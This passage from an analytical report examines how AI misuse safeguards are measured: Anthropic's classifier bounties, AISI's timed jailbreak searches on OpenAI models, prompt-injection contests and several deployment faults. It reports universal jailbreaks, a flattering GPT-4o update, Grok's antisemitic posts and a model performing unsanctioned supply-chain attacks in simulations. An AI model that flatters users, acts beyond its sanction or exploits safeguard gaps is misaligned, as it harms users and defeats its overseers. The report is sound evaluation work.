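The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26 per cent of all outcomes. That error rate hardly matters in a test of 10,000 prompts, but a single wrong grade could change the result when the main finding is that four people succeeded. Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

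### Why the results do not conflict

Participants got past the classifiers in the public demonstration within about a week, but this does not by itself refute the paper, because the demonstration and the bounty tested different systems under different conditions. In the demonstration, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough. In the bounty, they usually got feedback once per report. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is far slower. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, whereas on a live service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

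The two results could differ this much by chance even if the systems were identical. If skilled people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would find none in a 4,720-hour bounty about 28 per cent of the time.

The automated result is compatible with both. About 440 of the 10,000 prompts succeeded, but the average of 4.4 per cent does not show whether the successes were scattered or came from one technique that worked on everything. Sharma and colleagues checked this separately and found that no single technique in their set answered all ten questions, but the winner of the demonstration was free to look for techniques outside that set.

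Pay may also have affected who took part. Anthropic paid out $95,000 during the bounty, including survey fees, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. A professional who expected to fail would have had better-paid work available, so the bounty is probably better evidence about curious and moderately motivated attackers than about determined ones.

Anthropic's later accounts can confuse the two exercises. In its summary of the first generation, Anthropic writes that "one universal jailbreak was found" in a bug bounty. That description matches the public demonstration, which also offered prizes, but not the earlier invitation-only bounty.

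### The classifiers in production

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on. The classifiers were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than the ASL-2 baseline, which relied on measures such as refusal training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but could not rule it out. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

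Anthropic had not run its largest tests with human red-teamers on the system it was releasing. The demonstration was about chemical weapons, and the bounty used a prototype that refused almost half of all traffic. The production classifiers were smaller and had to refuse less. Anthropic lists these differences and says there is no guarantee that the deployed system is as robust.

It could, however, recompute the automated results. The release candidate blocked 99.7 per cent of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. On stored attacks from an earlier bounty, it blocked 98.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. People had designed those attacks against earlier classifiers, and nobody had yet spent thousands of hours studying the new ones, so the higher score doesn't show that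 the new system would have withstood red-teaming for longer.

Anthropic also checked coverage, the range of dangerous topics that the classifiers recognise. The classifiers blocked 64.6 per cent of the questions in WMDP and 72.3 per cent in VCT, two published tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and every question in an internal set about planning an attack. Both published tests leave out the most dangerous material, and Anthropic did not intend to block every question in them. A reader therefore needs to know what the developer wants to block to judge whether 65 per cent is too low or too high.

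Before the release, participants in a bounty programme attacked the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and internal teams and outside partners tested release candidates. The testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it had identified effective fixes. The bounty then continued on Opus 4, with rewards of up to $26,000 paid only to people who find a jailbreak. Anthropic calculates that the top reward works out to about $520 an hour for a skilled person who takes 50 hours to find one.

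The argument for release relied partly on how quickly the safeguard could be repaired. To test this, researchers divided about 16,000 stored red-team prompts by date. They had a language model write variations on the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days. False refusals on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The test probably overstates how well future repairs would work, because both halves came from the same red-teaming programme and are likely to share many ideas.

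From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. That share depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. For example, if a new public jailbreak appeared every 50 days and worked for five days before being fixed, one would be available 10% of the time. A developer can routinely measure how long its fixes take, but only people looking for jailbreaks can show how often new ones appear.

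Anthropic committed to reassessing the whole argument at least once a year, and also before releasing a model with significantly different capabilities or offering an existing model through a new product. If monitoring revealed a change that could weaken the argument, a designated officer would have 30 days to investigate and act.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further attacks on the first design had exposed weaknesses, largely because the output classifier did not have access to the request. The attacks also reduced the model's performance. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that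 attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was more robust but used 50 per cent more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. They then tried a two-stage system in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. In the version they call production-grade, the first stage is a probe that uses activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

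| | Last generation | Exchange classifier | Two-stage system | Production-grade system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to last generation | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Share of live traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

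The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the first paper's 0.38 per cent, which would be a reduction of almost 90 per cent. But the earlier figure came from 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Compared with their own version of the last-generation system, the rate fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, or by about a third. The rate also includes correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused must be somewhat lower. Scientists may be refused by mistake more often than other users, since the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

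A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Counting these includes partial successes in the results, as Willison had wanted. Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not get answers to all eight questions.

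The ranking in the bottom row is less certain than it looks. If the production-grade system were as vulnerable as the last generation, 198,000 queries would uncover between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, they would uncover one or none almost half the time. Even these figures assume that queries are independent, but a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea.

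Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants practice questions with grading criteria, and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, which counts in favour of the newer systems. But the size of the effect is unknown, and the systems also protected different models.

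How well the two-stage system held up depended on who attacked it. In the bounty, no jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* published by the machine-learning conference ICLR highlights this result, which is based on more than 560,000 queries. But a footnote in the full paper by Cunningham and colleagues reports that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not extend to the best available attackers.

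### What each new version required

Anthropic measured the production-grade system's refusals by running it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a service with ten million daily requests would produce about 5,000 refusals a day, enough to estimate the rate precisely and notice quickly if it changed. The computation the system uses is just as easy to measure again for a new version, but measuring the number of high-risk vulnerabilities and the hours needed to find them required a new red-teaming campaign each time.

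Stored attacks are easy to replay, but their results are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the queries from their bounty against several setups. A model with refusal training but no classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a similar model in the automated test. The models and grading standards differed, but the prompts probably account for most of the gap. To get past the classifiers, bounty participants had often changed the questions so much that even a model without refusal training gave harmful answers only about 16 per cent of the time. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5 per cent. Later classifiers did better still, but the researchers warn that nobody had designed these attacks to beat them.

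For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues tested probes and classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, all from red-teamers whose attacks were never used in training. Such replays let them compare dozens of designs before paying anyone to attack one. They still conclude that periodic human red-teaming must accompany synthetic tests, because developers who rely on the tests alone can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases.

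Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, draw on both kinds of evidence. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judges that catastrophic risks remain low "given our current mitigations", so the judgement depends on the evidence for those mitigations. A more recent Anthropic risk report has a separate section on the availability and repair of highly effective universal jailbreaks.

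One useful check on safeguards against cyber attacks can be run without attackers. Claude Fable 5's classifiers send the cyber requests they detect to the less capable Opus 4.8, and on cyber tests the protected system performs about as well as Opus 4.8. A program can repeat this comparison for every release. The comparison measures how much help someone gets by asking directly, but not how much they would get with a jailbreak.

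According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 extends the two-stage design beyond weapons questions, using a probe and a second classifier for cyber requests, and now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities while still blocking the same search in compiled programs. After a change like this, Anthropic has to relabel some of its stored prompts before it can recompute a meaningful refusal rate. It also needs red-teamers who know how to attack software, because past red-teaming on chemistry and biology questions reveals little about how well the classifiers recognise an exploit.

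## UK AI Security Institute tests of successive models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic organised most of the tests of its Constitutional Classifiers itself, whereas AISI attacks other organisations' safeguards. AISI has done so for several developers and generations of models. Its main result is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In 2026, OpenAI also described how it used AISI's findings before releasing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI did not conclude in either case that the repaired safeguards would withstand another search.

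### How AISI's red team works

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the developer's usage policy. For the timed comparisons in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if the forbidden answers were also about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This excludes attacks that get past the safeguards but leave the model too confused to be useful. The requirement is stricter than in Anthropic's bounty, where an answer passed if it earned half the marks of an unguarded model's answer.

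Each company's policy defines what counts as a violation, so the same answer could count as a successful attack on one developer's system but not on another's. A comparison between two developers is fair only if AISI sends both systems requests that both companies forbid.

Companies take part in this work voluntarily. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), an unofficial summary of an OpenAI announcement, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The exercise covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI provided non-public testing resources and special configurations. For example, a configuration with one filter switched off can show whether the next filter would stop an attack by itself. The extra access helped AISI find failures that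 outside attackers would have had more trouble reproducing.

AISI reports each jailbreak to the developer, which tries to reproduce it and changes the safeguards, and then AISI attacks again. According to the same summary, OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities within one business day in a parallel exercise with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. Working in rounds is good for repairing safeguards, but it makes them hard to measure because the system keeps changing between attacks. To measure them, a developer has to leave the system unchanged for a while, as Anthropic did during its public demonstration.

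Much of the public information about these exercises comes from the developers, who summarise AISI's findings in their system cards. OpenAI has included unflattering results, but it chooses the wording and level of detail.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described comes from a comparison of two unnamed leading systems released between 2024 and 2025. AISI tried to get both systems to answer requests related to biological weapons. The expert broke the earlier system with an already public vulnerability, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar.

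AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection that several companies added, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But progress was uneven, and AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

AISI experts needed very different amounts of time to jailbreak two recent frontier models from different companies using biological requests. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some systems. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its products it protects with the best ones.

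Safeguards within a single model also varied by subject, and biological misuse was usually much harder to unlock than other kinds. Companies have built some monitors specifically for biology, and these don't stop requests for malware. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about the forbidden material, whereas security professionals legitimately do much of what a cyber attacker does. Safeguards had gaps even within one subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

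Testers broke the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about as quickly as those on poorly defended commercial models. Users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusal training and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls. A claim that "safeguards now take hours to break" is therefore true only of particular systems, subjects and forms of access.

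### How much a search time proves

Hours are a useful unit because they translate into wages, and because every extra hour gives the developer another chance to notice an attacker and close the account. But the rise from ten minutes to seven hours comes from one timed result per system. Suppose that a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of work. Search times then vary widely by luck alone, and the chance that two equally strong systems produce times at least *k* times apart is

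2 / (1 + *k*).

For the fortyfold gap that AISI reports, this is about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Under this assumption, the times support the claim that the later system was harder to break, but they give only a very rough idea of how much harder it was.

AISI's description of the work is better evidence than the ratio. A system that can be broken with a published attack gives little protection against anyone who can search the web, while one that can be broken only with a new attack invented by an expert keeps out most people. This would still be true if the expert had been lucky and finished in two hours instead of seven.

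Experts who attack a system in 2025 also know what worked in 2024, so the recorded time may understate how much the safeguards improved. Repeated cooperation between AISI and a developer can have the opposite effect and make the time overstate the improvement. If the developer fixes whatever AISI reports, its safeguards may become especially good at stopping the kinds of attack that AISI's staff tend to try. AISI would then need longer on each new model, but an outsider who tries different attacks might not. Including some testers who haven't seen their colleagues' notes would help separate the two effects.

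Testers' access matters at least as much as their experience. A tester who can see which classifier blocked a message, and why, can quickly abandon a bad idea, whereas a customer sees only a refusal and has to guess. Seven hours with inside information may be equivalent to weeks without it. Times from different exercises are comparable only if the testers had the same access, which developers have changed from one model to the next.

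In February 2026, AISI reported an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For an attacker with such a tool, part of the effort would be computing time, as in FAR.AI's tests, so expert hours alone would not measure how hard a system is to jailbreak.

Finally, the test measures only the time to the first success. A stack with one weakness that takes an expert seven hours to find gets the same score as a stack with 50 weaknesses, each much harder to find, if the expert can expect to find one of them in seven hours. Repairing only the weakness that was found would leave none in the first stack and 49 in the second.

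### Rates from a public contest

A public contest produces far more data. In the Agent Security Challenge, described in a joint paper by AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI, contestants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, an average of about 82,000 per model. If 3 per cent of the attempts against a given model succeeded and the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be only about 0.1 percentage points. The true margin is wider because one contestant may send hundreds of versions of the same idea, but the contest can still rank models in a way that a handful of timed searches cannot.

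AISI used attacks selected from the contest to test whether more capable models are more robust. It compared each model's average attack success rate with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. If the comparison covered all 22 models, chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about one time in six. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences, which is consistent with the large differences between companies in its timed tests.

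The contest cannot replace the timed searches, because a low overall success rate may hide one technique that works almost every time. The same could have happened in Anthropic's automated test. AISI also selected the attacks, so their success rate doesn't measure how often an average attempt by a member of the public would succeed.

### GPT-5.5: six hours and an unverified repair

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. AISI had tested both its ability to attack computer networks and its safeguards. AISI's post *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* describes it as one of the strongest models AISI has tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that the simulation involved 32 steps on a corporate network and would take an expert about 20 hours, and that the model succeeded in one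 of ten attempts. AISI judged that this may indicate an ability to attack at least small, poorly protected company networks without human guidance once an attacker has access to them, although the simulation omitted defences that real networks often have. A jailbreak could therefore let an attacker use the model to carry out such attacks.

OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. As a further safeguard, a fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which compared each answer with a list of threats and blocked any answer it judged high-risk. Verified security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

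AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic sessions, where the model uses tools over many turns. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI for the follow-up test had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards were effective. AISI's published result therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before the updates.

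OpenAI hired other outside teams to attack the cyber safeguards, and reports that the launch configuration blocked all the serious, verified jailbreaks from their campaigns. This test replayed known attacks, so it doesn't show how long AISI would have needed to find a new jailbreak.

The six hours were for cyber requests and the seven hours in the earlier test were for biological ones. AISI had found cyber and other non-biological requests much easier to unlock, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had stopped improving. Six hours may well have been an improvement for cyber safeguards, but one search of one version is not enough to tell.

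### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI first gave a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing before the broader release in July 2026. A staged release gives testers more time to report findings that can still change what most users receive.

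OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as OpenAI's most robust so far. Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations and pause an answer that may be harmful while another model checks it. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards. That figure does not show how much harmful activity still gets through. OpenAI concedes that the stricter settings also obstruct legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of biological cases and 80.6 per cent of cyber cases.

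OpenAI also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. The researchers tested the best jailbreak they found on CyberGym, a set of practical cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10 per cent, and after OpenAI added further protections, it solved none.

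Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They had worked with OpenAI on many earlier launches and knew its systems well. OpenAI gave them a connection that behaved like the product but also revealed the classifiers' decisions and the monitoring model's reasoning. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

AISI had similar inside information, including the exact wording of the policies that the monitor enforces. It tested in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system after each set of reports. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cyber skills. Some let the model complete long tasks that involved finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.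 By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks in AISI's reports, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only a single task, because a serious cyber attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will soon give up. Like Anthropic's model of a weapons project, this argument fails against a universal jailbreak that lasts through a long session, and AISI found such jailbreaks.

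The danger to the public may have been smaller than the red-team result suggests. Real attackers cannot read the monitor's reasoning, and they risk losing an ordinary account if they experiment on it for hours. OpenAI kept a rapid-response team and planned to continue automated and outside testing after the release. It also argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them against well-protected targets, so defenders gain from having it early. These arguments depend on how fast OpenAI detects misuse in practice, which AISI's rounds did not measure.

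AISI's times do not show whether the safeguards got stronger between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. "Six hours" and "within hours" are about the same, but a tester with a full view of the monitor should work faster, so similar times could hide a real improvement. It is also possible that OpenAI added layers of safeguards without closing the routes that AISI's experts knew best. OpenAI could find out by having AISI attack both models with the same access and deadline.

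### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. A successful jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra is therefore more dangerous than one of either earlier model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusal training fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

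The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those earlier models, so OpenAI expected them to do badly. Like Anthropic's stored attacks, such prompts can make a new system look stronger than it is. OpenAI partly corrects for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it did not use in training. It also runs attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

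The jailbreak tests behind Astra's refusal rates cover the model alone, without classifiers or bans. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also had to get past the classifiers, so Astra's refusal rates and the hours AISI spent on its jailbreaks measure different things. A model that refuses more often should make the full set of safeguards harder to break, but no formula converts a refusal rate into hours of expert work.

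OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan, which tested Astra, with safeguards enabled, on 1,810 attacks from two of its public contests in 2026. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an AI agent that reads it, so the victim is usually the agent's user. When the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are useful evidence about resistance to hijacking, but a company could greatly improve that resistance without making it any harder for a malicious customer to get help with malware.

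In a late September post, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The finding concerns what the model does without a malicious user, so it is little evidence of how well the model's safeguards resist a malicious user who has a jailbreak.

### Tested versions and released versions

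The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 is the clearest of several gaps between the system AISI tested and the one the public received. AISI tests models before launch, while the developer is still changing them. For GPT-5.5, it received what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint, a saved copy of the model close to the planned release, and another copy with weaker refusals for measuring the model's full cyber ability. OpenAI also generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power per answer. It tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter.

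One model name may cover several systems at once. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while users of Codex, its programming tool, stayed on the July versions. It applied the same set of safeguards to both. However, classifiers that read a model's activations need retraining for each model, so "the same safeguards" can include newly trained parts. OpenAI does not use these classifiers for Luna. The jailbreaks that AISI found before the July launch are evidence about the July versions, and someone has to try them on the August versions to learn whether they work there.

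Astra's safeguards vary between customers. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, and plans to give verified defenders more freedom. A red-teamer on an ordinary account may face weaker refusals than a known offender, but stronger restrictions than a criminal who has stolen a defender's login.

AISI can close part of the gap with little effort by testing its old jailbreaks on the public product once a model is on sale. For GPT-5.5, this would have avoided the configuration problem because it required no special version from OpenAI. It would also have revealed any fix that worked in the laboratory but never reached customers.

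### What a confirmed fix proves

When a developer reproduces a jailbreak, changes its safeguards and sees the jailbreak fail, it has shown that one attack no longer works. The zero that OpenAI reports for its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 is a result of this kind, and OpenAI specifies that it applies to that attack. AISI expects that more testing would find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that the repairs to GPT-5.6 blocked individual attacks but left others like them possible.

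How much a fix helps depends on how many weaknesses remain. Suppose that a stack has ten, all equally easy to find, and that an expert needs six hours on average to find the first. Closing one raises the average to six hours and 40 minutes, a change no red team would notice. Closing five raises it to 12 hours. If the stack had only two weaknesses, closing one would double the time. The replay test therefore gives the same result whether a confirmed fix is almost worthless or very valuable.

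Some repairs change the design and may close many routes at once, as Anthropic's exchange classifier seems to have done. But to show an improvement from search times alone, a developer would need about 33 independent searches before a repair and 33 after it. That would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the average time, if luck affects each search as much as in the earlier calculation. If the average starts at six hours, the searches would take about 600 hours of expert work. Anthropic's bounties took several times as much work, so a developer could do this for a major release, but not for every classifier update. Testers can get weaker evidence of improvement in an afternoon by trying variations of the jailbreak that the developer has just blocked.

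The overlap between teams could also show how much remains to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two red teams attack the same unchanged version separately, the equivalent estimate is

total weaknesses ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both.

If two teams each found ten weaknesses, five of them in common, the estimated total would be about 20. With only one in common, the estimate would be about 100, and repairing all 19 known weaknesses would leave most of the total unrepaired. OpenAI had AISI and four private teams testing GPT-5.6, so it could have tried this method by giving them all the same fixed version. The testers would have to agree on when two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Because some weaknesses are easier to find than others, teams' findings overlap more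 than they would by chance, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

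## Updates and configuration faults that routine checks missed

The weaknesses that AISI found mattered only if somebody attacked the system. A live service can also develop faults without an attack, when the developer retrains a model, moves traffic between servers or changes a setting. Routine checks are largely meant to catch such faults, but they missed them in several cases from 2025 and 2026.

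OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best documented of these cases, because the company published two accounts of it. The update made the model flatter its users. Although no misuse safeguard failed, the case is relevant because it shows how a developer weighed good metrics against the doubts of its own experts.

### GPT-4o: a flattering model that passed its tests

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by training them further. It first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and user approval. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

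OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides praising users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

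The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which run stored questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's specialists also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

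OpenAI released the update with favourable numbers but despite vague misgivings among some of its experts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

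The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that has learned to flatter users will therefore do well on such a test. Testing more users would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

Much of this doesn't apply to misuse safeguards, because anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, whereas only the people who get past a weakened classifier are likely to notice the weakness. But OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product surfaces, and that gap matters for safeguards too. An update intended to improve a model's personality could reach users without red-teaming, even though further training can weaken refusals.

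In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later announced broader changes to its launch process. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a launch if qualitative evidence alone pointed to problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good.

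That last commitment may be hard to keep, because experienced testers probably have vague doubts about many releases. A developer needs a way to turn a doubt into a test. In April, the specialists could have described a few dozen bad plans to the old and new models and compared how much each one praised them. This would have taken perhaps a day.

### Faults outside the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that runs its models. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August.

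A misconfiguration on 25 August caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code released at about the same time exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The bug sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word. A patch from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the patch, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

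Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests hardly changes an average. Even if every misrouted answer had been useless, a model that normally scored 80 per cent on a benchmark would still have scored 79.4. A direct check of the routing is much more sensitive. Sending 375 unrelated requests through the live service and recording which servers answered would have given a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one misrouted request. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has added a test for unexpected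 characters to its release process.

Anthropic reports no effect on safeguards, but a similar fault in a classifier could be serious. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If that server had also lacked a working classifier, an attacker who reached it by luck could probably have stayed there for a whole conversation, while the classifier's average recall fell by less than one percentage point.

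Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, changed much more visibly in July 2025. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed the change to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought back old instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engineers found the responsible lines through experiments, including removing parts of the instructions. xAI then deleted the old code and published the new system prompt.

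The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI as saying that the update was "independent of the underlying language model". That explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The timing suggests that the code update was the trigger, but the two sets of instructions may have reinforced each other.

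If xAI's account is right, a test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after the update. A program could have caught the change by checking the full text that the live system sent to the model against an approved copy. That check would not have shown whether the added lines were harmful, so someone would still have had to read or test them.

### A classifier that did not run

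The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's own risk report on a lapse in a misuse safeguard. The company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and give feedback on them. The lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

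The cause was a setting meant for internal testing. It turned off blocking and, unintentionally, the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alarms. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search its retained conversations. Reviewers read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of red-teaming and found none that gave an attacker usable help. This is reassuring, although reviewers would not have seen a request disguised well enough for Sonnet 5 to miss it.

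More red-teaming of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because red-teamers attack systems on which the classifiers are running. The gap was a fault in how the company had set up a safeguard, like the configuration problem that kept AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and it is weak evidence about the quality of the safeguard itself.

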